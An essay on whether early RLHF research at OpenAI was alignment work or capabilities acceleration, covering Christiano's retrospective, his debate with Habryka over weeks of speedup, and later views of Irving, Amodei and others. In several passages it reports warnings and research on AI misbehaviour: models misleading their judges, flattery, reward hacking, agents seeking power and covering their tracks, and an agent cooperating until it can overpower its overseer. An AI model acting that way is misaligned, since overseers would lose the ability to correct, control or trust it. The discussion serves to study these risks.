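Christiano published a retrospective on RLHF research in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release. He had left OpenAI two years earlier and was running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he had founded. The post covers his own work from 2017 to 2020, which he said he still stood behind, and its body doesn't discuss ChatGPT. Much later, he added a footnote because readers had understood the post in very different ways. The footnote includes his rough guess that his work at OpenAI made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

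He wrote that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical for mundane reasons. They therefore took little interest in the deeper problems he wanted to work on, such as how to train a system when people can't tell whether its actions are good. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered an experiment in which a program would stand in for the human judge. This would have been enough to show that a system could learn from a practical amount of feedback. Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing.

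Christiano wanted to move on to language models quickly. In mid-2017 his colleague Alec Radford helped him build a prototype using an older type of neural network, but the results weren't promising enough to scale up. He hoped to have RLHF working on language models by the middle of 2018 and a first version of iterated amplification by about the end of that year. He now says both forecasts were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 with a similar plan, which was to start with RLHF and go beyond it using debate. He was even more convinced than Christiano that language models were the right place to study it. In 2018 he started a larger team, which had to build much of its own software for large language models because it was working in parallel with the GPT-2 project.

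Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind. He says their follow-up paper refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some team members then began applying it to OpenAI's products, and this effort became a separate team under Ryan Lowe, which produced InstructGPT. Others worked on tasks where people needed help from AI. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike succeeded him.

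This history partly supports both sides. Christiano was already planning amplification when he started work on RLHF, and the papers on debate and book summaries fit his account. But the same small team prepared the method for commercial use. He describes this as an ordinary part of the project, so this was not a case of a company taking a pure safety technique from reluctant inventors.

### His case for the work

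Christiano mainly argues that researchers make progress by solving real problems one at a time. In his view, it is hard to persuade people that RLHF would work but wouldn't fix some speculative future problem when nobody has built RLHF or seen the problem, and harder still when existing models misbehave in many simpler ways. A working system also lets researchers test their predictions about how it will fail. He thought the safety community was taking weak theoretical arguments too seriously and that the uncertainties were very large.

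Building RLHF could also show which other research was unnecessary. He argued that much of the earlier alignment work mattered only if learning from people required an impossible number of judgements. For example, finding a way to infer someone's goals from a handful of observations is less urgent once a few thousand comparisons are enough. Researchers can then concentrate on cases where the judgements themselves are wrong.

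Christiano also thought that safety researchers needed practice in turning ideas into working systems. He wrote that Yudkowsky often dismissed plans as too complicated to work, although some were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters. In Christiano's experience, people can build complicated things in small steps. He worried that if the alignment community avoided every problem whose solution might make AI useful, its members would have little engineering experience when they finally had a method worth using.

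### His answers to critics

The objection most relevant to the label is that RLHF made AI more profitable and therefore hastened dangerous capabilities. Christiano replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that imitation worked nearly as well and that developers could fix many obvious faults with cruder methods. He expected RLHF to become more important as models improved, but thought companies would by then be certain to develop it themselves. He expected safety research in general to account for little of AI progress, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed AI up.

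Readers found it strange to see this so soon after ChatGPT. In the InstructGPT experiments, contractors also preferred answers from models trained with RLHF to answers from models trained by imitation 73% of the time. That makes "nearly as well" hard to accept as a description of the models' answers, though it is easier to defend as a claim about sales. In the comments, Christiano said ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good dialogues, because the chat format and easy access mattered more.

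This reply weakens Christiano's own case for RLHF. If imitation works nearly as well as RLHF, then RLHF did little harm, but it also did little to make existing models behave better. He can accept this because most of the benefits he claims came from doing the research. But he also wrote that using RLHF to fix the basic alignment problems of base models was valuable, and that claim is weaker if, as he says in the same post, most of those problems have other, "hackier" fixes.

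He also objected to delaying AI by declining to make it do what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones, which might keep taxes low but would probably increase the harm they do. He added that holding RLHF back would create an overhang, with slower progress at first and more abrupt progress later. The tax analogy is persuasive to someone who expects powerful AI to arrive at about the same time whatever safety researchers do, but someone who thinks delay is the best protection available might accept the added harm to get it.

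Wentworth objected that RLHF covers up problems. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or train a model with weak judges and have stronger judges check the results. For example, raters could spend five minutes on each computer program a model writes, and experts could later spend an hour on each. The faults that only the experts find would show what the model had learned to get past the raters. Christiano thought RLHF made such experiments easier, because it can produce systems that mislead their judges, which is the realistic failure researchers want to study. He also doubted that visible faults would have forced companies to look for deeper solutions, and thought they would have adopted RLHF later or patched the faults in other ways.

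That is a good answer about researchers, who can choose to check what is behind the approval score, but it is less reassuring about companies, since OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o without requiring a test for flattery.

Some safety researchers had argued that RLHF was more dangerous than imitation because it favours whatever scores well instead of copying people. Christiano called the question complicated, but thought this was probably false for equally useful models and expected any difference to be small. He wrote that if RLHF did carry special risks, studying them would be much better protection than hoping nobody else thought of the method.

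Christiano conceded most to the objection that the whole approach is hopeless. On this view, if people can't align powerful AI by training it on evaluations of its behaviour, RLHF isn't a first step towards anything, and the research may mislead people about how hard the problem is. He agreed that this would be a strong argument against RLHF if the premise were true. But he pointed out that almost all the reasons to expect failure apply to systems above human level, and nobody knows how far above. He thought it was an open empirical question whether models would fake good behaviour despite simple countermeasures, and that existing arguments might justify a 50% probability that they would, but not 90%. His view that RLHF was valuable alignment research therefore depends partly on a forecast about much more powerful systems, and a critic confident that the approach will fail can reject that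 view without disputing his account of 2017 to 2020.

On 11 December 2022, eleven days after ChatGPT's release, Christiano had a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. Alfour was worried about AI systems becoming parts of larger systems that nobody had aligned, and Christiano broadly agreed that RLHF wouldn't help with this. He also said that if developers used human evaluators to train away the risk of a takeover, failures might appear only once systems had passed human level.

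Christiano also wrote in the retrospective that improving or studying RLHF isn't "automatically 'alignment'" and isn't necessarily good on balance. He thought researchers should be able to argue that their project addresses an important failure. He was particularly interested in failures too rare or too dangerous to train on, and in questions whose answers human judges can't easily check. He also wanted researchers to find cases where a model evidently has knowledge that it doesn't share with the user, and to create small, controlled examples of the most dangerous behaviour, such as an agent that cooperates until it is able to overpower its overseer.

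### What Christiano got wrong

In the comments, he conceded that the best argument against the value of his work was about timing. Most of the methods meant to follow RLHF hadn't worked very well with GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only with later models, so safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on approaches better suited to small models.

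Christiano said his big miscalculation was expecting debate, and methods that break a task into parts, to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie. Curie is a version of GPT-3 that outsiders usually estimate has about 7 billion parameters. He was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. If he meant parameters, the methods needed models with roughly 700 billion, four times as many as the largest GPT-3.

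This weakens the stepping-stone argument considerably, because a head start on RLHF is worth much less if the methods built on it need models that don't exist yet. But the mistake isn't evidence of bad faith, since a researcher who only wanted a good product would have had no reason to care about when debate would start working.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalled telling Christiano and others over the previous two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. He remembered Christiano thinking a large effect was unlikely, because people who wanted to advance capabilities would already be working on RLHF if it were so valuable, but acknowledged that he might be misremembering. If his account is right, some safety researchers were privately discussing whether RLHF would accelerate AI well before ChatGPT, and Christiano overestimated the industry's ability to spot an opportunity.

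Habryka also complained that researchers had told him their work on RLHF made a real difference and might not have happened without them, which he found hard to reconcile with the defence that somebody else would have done it anyway. Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF sooner or later, and that his work was valuable because it made RLHF available before it was commercially important.

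Both could be true. Suppose, for example, that safety researchers got RLHF working in 2019 and that companies would otherwise have developed it by 2022, when they had models worth selling. The researchers would gain three years to study it without making products arrive any sooner. But if the companies would have needed until 2024, the same research would also bring those products forward by two years. Christiano's defence therefore requires companies to have been slow to start on RLHF but quick to develop it once it mattered.

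### Christiano on acceleration, later in 2023

Christiano discussed RLHF again on the Dwarkesh Podcast later in 2023, while still at the Alignment Research Center. Patel asked how he had found a theoretical idea that mattered so much in practice. Christiano said that RLHF was a simple and natural thing to try and that he had expected it to happen at some point, so his contribution was "mostly a case of acceleration". He meant that he had made RLHF arrive sooner, not that he had sped up AI as a whole.

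Patel then put to him the critics' argument that RLHF had helped create ChatGPT, which had drawn billions of dollars and many talented people into AI. Christiano compared AI technology to a basket that contains both raw capabilities and ways of getting a system to do what people want. Anyone who improves alignment, he said, therefore also contributes to the other harms of a technology that works. He gave the example of authoritarian rulers, who currently need large numbers of people to carry out their orders but might not if they had reliable AI.

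He guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had been bad on balance, considering only its effect on the speed of AI. He thought it was less bad than a general acceleration because it had also made governments and the public start preparing. He still considered alignment research worthwhile, since he expected it to reduce the risk of an AI takeover significantly before it sped up AI by anything like a year. He said that people who wanted to slow AI down should not start by cutting alignment research.

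Christiano also argued that alignment research could never do more harm than good if the only harm from faster AI were less time for alignment research. This is true of the field as a whole, because stopping all alignment research to save time for it would make no sense. But a single project can take away more time than it saves, which was the critics' complaint about RLHF. Christiano's better reason for valuing time was that governments and institutions were also using it to prepare.

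He conceded more to the critics in these comments than in the January retrospective. He accepted that alignment research in general advances capabilities as a side effect, but he didn't say that working on RLHF had been a mistake.

### Irving

In July 2022, while Irving was at DeepMind, the AXRP podcast episode *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* covered three of his projects and presented them as preparation for debate. In one, language models looked for flaws in language models. The other two were about getting models to support their claims with citations and working out how uncertain models should be about the quality of an answer. So Irving was still pursuing the plan that Christiano says he had in 2017, at a different company and before ChatGPT existed.

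Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 and joined the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, the following April. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that technical safety work in AI laboratories "both improves safety and speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI". He had hoped the benefits would outweigh the risks, and he thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases. But he found them "uneasy to live in day to day", and he was relieved to do work he was confident was good overall.

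Irving didn't name RLHF, but it was a large part of his work in those laboratories, so his remark probably applies to it. He was uncomfortable with an argument that he still largely accepted. This discomfort wasn't his main reason for moving, and he gave more space to the slow pace of safety research and the need for governments to coordinate. He ended by asking other technical people to join the institute, so he had some reason to emphasise the drawbacks of working in a company.

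In 2026 Irving announced that he was leaving the institute to start a nonprofit for alignment research. He had believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted better inside companies, where researchers had access to the most advanced models. In *Reflections on AISI* he called this belief "a bad take" and blamed it on his "AI lab blinders". He wrote that safety teams in companies choose from a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. He still thought that some work, such as reinforcement learning at full scale, was easiest to do there.

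Irving didn't apply this to the RLHF years, but it could support the view that too many safety researchers spent those years working on the companies' models. He has also come to favour slowing AI development. In a 2026 interview he told Tom Reed that he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years and that governments should already have begun to slow the race towards it. He doesn't say in these statements whether he regrets his work on RLHF, though someone with that view might well regret having sped AI up.

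### Leike, Schulman and the authors of later papers

Leike was head of the team responsible for RLHF when he praised ChatGPT's alignment in a 2023 conversation with Heaven. When he resigned in May 2024, he said publicly that safety had taken second place to products at OpenAI, and he then joined Anthropic. His complaint was about the company's priorities. It is compatible with the view that RLHF was good alignment research, and also with the view that the company used it for other purposes.

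Schulman's interview with Patel in May 2024 is the most detailed insider account of how OpenAI built ChatGPT, but he was explaining the engineering, not defending how the work is classified. By September 2026 he was chief scientist at another AI company, Thinking Machines. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) introduced him as the leader of the RLHF work that led to ChatGPT. Schulman began with reasons AI might still disappoint people, such as models having poor judgement in some areas and being unable to check themselves well enough.

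Schulman's motives came up in the debate between Christiano and Habryka. Christiano said that Schulman already specialised in reinforcement learning, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 in any case, and would have built RLHF or something equally good without the safety team. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help to commercialise AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Both were guessing, and neither said that anyone had made this argument to Schulman.

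None of these researchers is known to have published a reassessment comparable to Christiano's. The same is true of Ziegler, Stiennon and Ouyang, who were lead authors on the main papers on RLHF for language models and whose views are on record mostly in those papers. Hilton's post of August 2022 defended OpenAI's alignment research before there was an outcome to reassess. Their silence is poor evidence either way, because researchers who were never asked about a paper, or who have moved on to other problems, may have no reason to write about it again.

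### Amodei and the reason for scaling

Amodei's testimony suggests that RLHF may also have sped up AI in a way that has little to do with ChatGPT's popularity. In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders in late 2024, he said that the whole reason for scaling up language models at OpenAI was that existing ones "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". Chris Olah, another founder, added that Amodei's safety team also worked on scaling because they wanted to forecast trends in AI, and thought good forecasts would make people take them and their safety concerns seriously. Amodei agreed.

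Amodei had said something similar in 2019, long before critics were blaming RLHF for ChatGPT. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, reports that he explained the scaling of language models partly as a way to produce models that human feedback could be applied to. Christiano's history also fits this explanation. His 2017 prototype used a small, old-fashioned model and its results were unimpressive, so people who wanted to use human feedback on language had a reason to want better models.

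If Amodei is right, safety researchers helped to train larger models partly because they wanted to do RLHF, and training larger models is clearly capabilities research. Critics mostly object that RLHF turned GPT-3.5 into a product, so they may be focusing on the wrong stage. In the comments on his retrospective, Christiano said that the strongest argument for harm was about safety-minded people helping to train language models, "not the RLHF stuff". But the two are hard to separate if people helped to train the models partly so that they could do RLHF.

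"The whole reason" is probably an exaggeration, since Olah immediately gave another and OpenAI also wanted more capable models for their own sake. OpenAI might still have tried something larger without this motive, because the success of GPT-2 gave it a good reason to do so whether or not anyone planned to add human feedback. But Amodei's remarks do show that some safety researchers regarded making models more capable as a necessary part of their programme.

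### Christiano in 2026

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee. The announcement credits him with "foundational work" on RLHF. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he has to stay out of all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI.

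Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, warned that people could irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term. He estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He gave two main reasons. AI may soon automate AI research, which could make capabilities advance extremely fast, and developers train agents with reinforcement learning "to get as much reward as they can", which could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks. He wrote that recent incidents suggested this was no longer just theoretical.

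His warning covers any reward that an agent could pursue at people's expense, so it is not a rejection of RLHF in particular. The statement doesn't mention RLHF, and developers in 2026 also reward agents for results that a program can check. His 2023 retrospective had already listed reward hacking and sudden betrayal by a capable system among the dangers that simple versions of RLHF might not prevent. By September 2026 he had more evidence for those dangers and expected them much sooner.

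In November, speaking as a private citizen, he gave the Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto, and a second interview to Patel. He opened the lectures by calling an AI takeover within three years a high risk, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In the interview he said AI companies should stop improving their algorithms for pre-training and reinforcement learning until they could protect them from theft, which he thought would take at least several months. Otherwise, a rival could steal the methods and race ahead if the companies later slowed down for safety reasons.

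Christiano and his colleagues' 2017 paper was itself an improvement in reinforcement learning, and they published it for anyone to use. His later argument for a pause doesn't imply that publishing such work was wrong in 2017, because it depends on superintelligence possibly being very close. He put the chance of it within a year at about one in three if developers didn't slow down. He had also said in 2023 that slower AI development would be good on balance, so supporting a pause wasn't a reversal.

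In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano as saying that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. In 2023, Christiano hoped that straightforward improvements to RLHF would give a good chance of aligning AI slightly beyond human level and leave harder problems for later. The two views are consistent, although the later problems now seem much nearer. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016. Christiano does not withdraw his defence of the early work on RLHF in any of these statements.

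### How much the testimony can establish

The inventors are the best source on their own plans, particularly where writing from before ChatGPT confirms their accounts. Christiano's posts from 2014 onwards, the 2018 debate paper and Amodei's remarks from 2019 make it very unlikely that they made up the safety motive afterwards. Their admissions are also credible because they had little to gain from them. Christiano had no need to tell his critics that he had misjudged the necessary model size by a factor of a hundred, and Irving could have recruited for the institute without mentioning his unease.

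Their ties to companies make other statements harder to assess. In September 2026 Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement for departing employees, which included a promise not to disparage the company. He disputed one published analysis of what the agreement meant legally and in practice, and said he had no OpenAI shares by the time he joined the US government. The agreement may have given him reason to be cautious in 2023, though he still wrote that people could reasonably consider ChatGPT's release "a really destructive decision by OpenAI". His seat on the board is a new reason for caution. When he announced it, some readers thought his position had softened his language, while another found the statement stark by his standards.

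The inventors can speak with much more authority about their own motives than about what would have happened without them. Christiano has no special knowledge of how quickly Google or a start-up would have developed RLHF, and his forecasts about his own field were sometimes badly wrong. Sincere motives also don't settle what effects the work had, since larger models would have been just as capable even if Amodei wanted them entirely for the sake of safety.

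## Estimates of how much RLHF sped up AI

Estimating how much RLHF sped up AI means comparing what happened with what would have happened if people had developed RLHF later or not at all. The most detailed public attempt is an exchange between Habryka and Christiano in early 2023, in the comments on Christiano's retrospective. Both were guessing, and often said so, but they explained enough of their reasoning to show which of their disagreements matter.

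### Ten billion dollars

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, did as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF, because he thought it was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also saw no sign that other laboratories were about to build their own RLHF systems, since by his count no capabilities-focused laboratory had done so in the year and a half between the two releases. He left out Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

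Christiano replied that GPT-3.5 was a much better base model than GPT-3, and that RLHF improved it only modestly more than supervised tuning did. He thought the chat format and easy access mattered more. In his view, ChatGPT made the public notice how good language models had become, and he thought GPT-4 would have done so a few months later if ChatGPT hadn't.

Christiano also objected more generally to crediting ChatGPT with $10 billion of investment. Someone who did so would presumably attribute similarly large effects to the founding of OpenAI, the decisions of Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the release of GPT-3. He wrote that these causes should add up to 100% of the variation in AI investment, "not 100000%".

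When Christiano asked for totals, Habryka guessed that AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion of it in new companies and the rest inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could differ by 50% from one year to another, and that about half of that variation depended on which products took off. That half would be $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of it. He didn't think this was too much for by far the biggest AI product in years.

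The totals settled much of the disagreement, because Christiano hadn't realised how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. Ten billion is 2% of 500 billion and 5% of 200 billion. Christiano said he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had raised investment by that much.

The total was also uncertain. Another commenter worked out how many people four big companies would have to hire to invest $50 billion each. If a salary is $300,000 and every dollar of pay needs two dollars of equipment, a new employee costs $900,000 a year. Each company would then have to hire about 55,000 people, on top of a workforce of roughly 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter thought $50 billion for all the major companies together was more likely. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies gives $150 billion, which raises ChatGPT's effect to nearly 7%.

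### Adding effects and adding variances

Christiano then withdrew part of his complaint about the adding up. The standard deviation measures how far a quantity typically strays from its average, and the variance is its square. When causes are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, but their standard deviations don't add up to the total standard deviation:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2.$$

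Suppose AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion. Its variance, measured in billions, is then 100 × 100, or 10,000. A cause that typically moves investment up or down by $10 billion contributes 10 × 10, or 100, so there is room for a hundred such causes. Their effects largely cancel out because some push investment up while others push it down. Adding up the sizes of the effects ignores this and gives $1,000 billion, ten times the standard deviation, which would make it look as if someone had exaggerated.

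Habryka acknowledged that he had also been thinking about the mathematics slightly wrongly. He had calculated his 8% to 20% by dividing one sum of money by another. In terms of variance, an effect of 10 billion explains 4% of the variation if products typically move investment by 50 billion, and less than 1% if they move it by 125 billion. This made his claim more modest than either of them had thought.

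The correction assumes that the causes are independent, but ChatGPT depended on OpenAI, GPT-3.5 and Microsoft's money together. Neither way of adding up the contributions therefore gives RLHF a fair share of the credit.

### From money to weeks

Christiano estimated that raising total investment by 2% to 5% might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. If progress were proportional to spending, an extra 5% for one year would produce 5% of a year's progress, or 2.6 weeks. For that increase to bring AGI forward by less than a week, each extra 1% of spending must produce less than 0.4% more progress. This is a reasonable assumption, because companies can't immediately turn money into chips and experienced researchers. Overall, he thought AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT.

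Habryka started from the same $10 billion but estimated a speedup of 8 to 16 weeks. He thought much of the money ChatGPT attracted would go directly towards AGI, while AI investment in general also funds many ordinary applications, so he counted each dollar as three to five. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies, which raises the average estimate even if it probably didn't happen. The multiplier alone accounts for the top of his range, since four times Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks is 4 to 16 weeks.

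That multiplier is the weakest number in the exchange. Habryka based it on an earlier guess that a dollar spent on AGI research speeds up AGI ten times as much as a dollar spent on applications, and he said he was hugely uncertain about that figure. Multiplying Christiano's range by it may also count some effects twice, because Christiano had already tried to include every effect in his range.

Christiano had suggested a better question, which was how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If the investment boom would otherwise have started then, and it made AI progress 10% faster, starting 15 weeks early was worth 1.5 weeks of progress at the old pace. If the boom made progress 25% faster, the early start was worth almost four weeks. To get Habryka's eight weeks, the boom would have had to make progress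 more than 50% faster. But if the boom would otherwise have started a year after ChatGPT, a speedup of about 15% would be enough.

So the two ranges partly reflect different beliefs about how likely the boom was to happen when it did. Christiano said that he consistently gives more weight to fundamentals, while Habryka gives more to chance and individual decisions.

Habryka later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% after reading that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users. The user count may be about three times too high, so it is a poor reason for such a large change.

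Both thought that measuring the speedup in weeks left out the number of new companies and people entering the field, which they considered important. Habryka feared that regulation would be much harder with both Google and Microsoft racing. Another commenter replied that big companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and that sudden advances might frighten the public into demanding regulation.

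### RLHF's share

These estimates cover how much the release of ChatGPT sped up AI. RLHF's contribution depends on how much of that effect was due to RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half of it to RLHF. Christiano gave no percentage, but he thought a model trained to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, which implies that RLHF's share was small. The 10% in the table is only an illustration of a small share.

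| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | If the release saved 1–4 weeks | If it saved 8–16 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5–2 weeks | 4–8 weeks |
| 10% | 1–3 days | 6–11 days |
| None | No effect | No effect |

The estimated speedup depends most on the assumption about what would have happened without RLHF, which can change it from two months to nothing. The multiplier changes the estimate by a factor of three to five, and the range for total investment changes it by a factor of 2.5.

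People preferred RLHF to supervised tuning in laboratory comparisons, but this doesn't settle how much RLHF sped up AI, because a somewhat worse chatbot might still have been very popular. One commenter guessed that RLHF is only modestly better than supervised tuning at producing good answers but has a larger advantage in avoiding bad ones. Since companies decide whether to release a product largely based on its bad answers, RLHF could matter a lot commercially even if the average answer improved little. Habryka later cited Bing's chatbot as an example, though it isn't clear how Microsoft trained it.

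Other commenters disagreed about what had impressed people. One thought journalists and investors would have been just as excited by a chatbot built from imitation and clever prompts. Another had text-davinci-002, the supervised model, write dialogues and found them unimpressive. They tried ChatGPT the day it was released and quickly felt that it was much better at conversation. This is one person's impression, and it doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the conversational data.

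Half seems high for RLHF's share, since free access and the chat format were also new, but a share near zero is hard to reconcile with how much companies feared embarrassing answers. Any share between 10% and 50% is defensible, so the estimated speedup ranges from about a day to eight weeks.

Christiano estimated that his own work brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not among the top 10, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020. Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days. His estimate doesn't measure the effect of RLHF as a whole, because it includes his work on early language model training and leaves out what his colleagues did. The period also ends almost two years before ChatGPT.

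A few days per person can also add up. If 100 people each brought powerful AI four days closer and their contributions were additive, together they brought it more than a year closer. In 2026, a commenter on *What just happened?* estimated that the whole AI safety community had sped up AI by two to four years at most. That is compatible with estimates of a few days for Christiano and a few weeks for ChatGPT, because each estimate is for the effect of removing something different from history.

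### Would others have developed RLHF anyway?

Based on conversations at OpenAI before he began working on RLHF, Christiano concluded that a world where nobody thought of using reinforcement learning on language models was "never remotely plausible". He thought that if companies had done without RLHF, it would most likely have been because cruder methods worked just as well.

Earlier work on preference-based reinforcement learning and Böhm and colleagues' summariser had already shown that the basic idea was available. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) traces machine learning from human advice back to the 1990s, when an agent learned to use advice written in a programming language to choose its actions.

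But between 2019 and 2022, few others turned the idea into general assistants. Lambert lists important applications to language models from only two companies in those years. OpenAI worked on summaries, instructions and answers based on web searches, while DeepMind worked on GopherCite, which supported its answers with citations, and the chatbot Sparrow. Habryka claimed that no other capabilities laboratory had an RLHF system, but DeepMind had Sparrow. Irving led Sparrow after leaving OpenAI, however, so it is weak evidence that DeepMind would have developed RLHF independently. Habryka said he would be more impressed by teams with no connection of this kind to Christiano and his colleagues.

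Google is a better test because it had strong language models and an interest in chat, and anyone there could read OpenAI's papers. Yet according to one participant in the exchange, its chatbot LaMDA had no RLHF in early 2022. This counts against Christiano's earlier expectation that companies would already be working on RLHF if it were so valuable. The same participant said that LaMDA didn't repeat itself the way Bing did, which somewhat supports Christiano's other argument, that careful supervised training could produce a decent chatbot.

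Outsiders were still slow to reproduce RLHF after ChatGPT. In October 2023, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick noted in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that very few open-source reward models existed, and that developers had published little about how they trained or tested them. Companies could have had private ones, and Direct Preference Optimization had recently let outsiders do without a separate reward model. Still, if RLHF had been easy to copy from the papers, one would expect more public examples after almost a year of intense interest.

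Some form of training on human preferences would almost certainly have arrived anyway, but the evidence doesn't show that it would have arrived at the same time. A delay of a few months to a couple of years seems possible. How quickly companies adopted RLHF after November 2022 is little help in estimating that delay, because they had already seen from ChatGPT how valuable RLHF was.

One commenter used the inevitability argument against Christiano, saying that if people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He was right, but the point about timing applies to harms too, since his work may also have given the industry a head start.

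### Does early progress slow later progress?

Christiano also argued that a world without RLHF would have built up an overhang. People would have underestimated language models for longer, and once they noticed, investment would have risen sharply and progress would have been more abrupt. He preferred that the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion. A company that has spent $1 billion on a promising system may be able to spend ten times as much on the next, but one that has already spent $10 billion would need $100 billion for the same step, so it would probably have to move more slowly.

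He cared about the speed of the last stage because he expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous. For the same reason, he thought that bringing a public awakening like the one ChatGPT caused forward by a week had done little harm, since not much work to reduce AI risk was going on in a typical week of 2018.

He claimed only that these effects would cancel "most of the benefits" of avoiding RLHF, so by his own account avoiding it would still have had some benefit. The argument is also hard to reconcile with his view that RLHF mattered little commercially. If RLHF sped up AI by only a few days, it can't have used up much of an overhang either.

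In *What just happened?*, Ngo objects that work compounds, since in the simplest model of progress, people who do something earlier can do more afterwards. Christiano himself had argued that AI would gradually speed up AI research, which implies that the effect of an early push grows over time. An overhang argument depends on some other input, such as hardware, holding progress back later. Ngo observes that safety-minded people used such arguments to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding, each time assuming that something else would remain scarce. He recalls Sam Altman saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster algorithmic progress would reduce a hardware overhang. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would make hardware more plentiful.

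Several replies in 2026 defended a more careful version of the argument. One commenter said everyone had always accepted that early work makes powerful AI arrive sooner. The claim was that AI would then improve more slowly at any given level of capability, because fewer chips would exist when it reached that level. Compounding doesn't refute this, since self-improving AI would also improve more slowly on fewer chips.

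Suppose that, with an early push, AI becomes nearly dangerous in 2030 and then takes 24 months to reach overwhelming power. Without the push, it becomes nearly dangerous in 2032 but then takes only 12 months, because far more chips are available. The push removes 24 months of preparation before the final stage and adds 12 months to that stage. It is worthwhile only if a month in the final stage is worth more than two earlier ones. Someone who thinks governments and researchers will act only when the danger is visible might accept that trade, while someone who thinks the basic science needs many quiet years would not.

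The careful version of the argument is coherent, but it depends on the supply of chips growing at about the same rate whether or not AI attracts attention. The commenter who defended it acknowledged that impressive demonstrations could increase investment in hardware and so undermine the argument. Another thought chip factories were already at capacity, so extra money couldn't increase the supply much. A third predicted that AI would probably start improving its own software before anyone had used up the spare hardware, and around the time spending on hardware was growing fastest. In that case, early attempts to use up the overhang were about as badly timed as possible.

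ChatGPT gave companies a strong reason to buy more hardware, so it is a poor example of progress that uses up spare hardware. The overhang argument may somewhat lower estimates of the harm from RLHF, but it doesn't show that the acceleration was good on balance.

### Investment since 2023

Ngo quotes two figures on the scale of the AI investment that followed. AI investment accounted for 39% of the growth in real US GDP in the first nine months of 2025, and the capital spending of five technology companies came to exceed global investment in oil and natural gas production. The 39% is a share of growth, so if the economy grew by 2%, AI investment contributed about 0.8 percentage points.

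Habryka's $10 billion no longer looks too high compared with spending on this scale. Both estimates may be too low, because they mostly treat ChatGPT as adding a fixed percentage to investment. If it raised the growth rate instead, the difference would widen every year. For example, if investment would have grown by 30% a year and ChatGPT raised this to 40%, investment after three years would be about 25% higher than without ChatGPT, well above the 2% to 5% discussed.

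But Christiano's account also predicts a boom. If the models were already good enough and people were bound to notice, investment in 2025 could have been almost as high without ChatGPT. Companies' plans before its release are more informative, but that evidence is mixed. In the summer of 2022, Microsoft was already looking for ways to put a stronger OpenAI model into its search engine, which supports Christiano's view. Google's "code red" supports Habryka's view, because it was a response to ChatGPT itself.

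The later figures also don't measure what the two were estimating. Habryka's total included start-ups, companies' internal budgets and possibly governments, while Ngo's figures cover the growth of one country and the capital spending of five companies. Even with a perfect record of investment, it would be uncertain how many weeks a given amount of money speeds up AI. Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive are too uncertain to show whether ChatGPT moved the date by 4 weeks or by 16.

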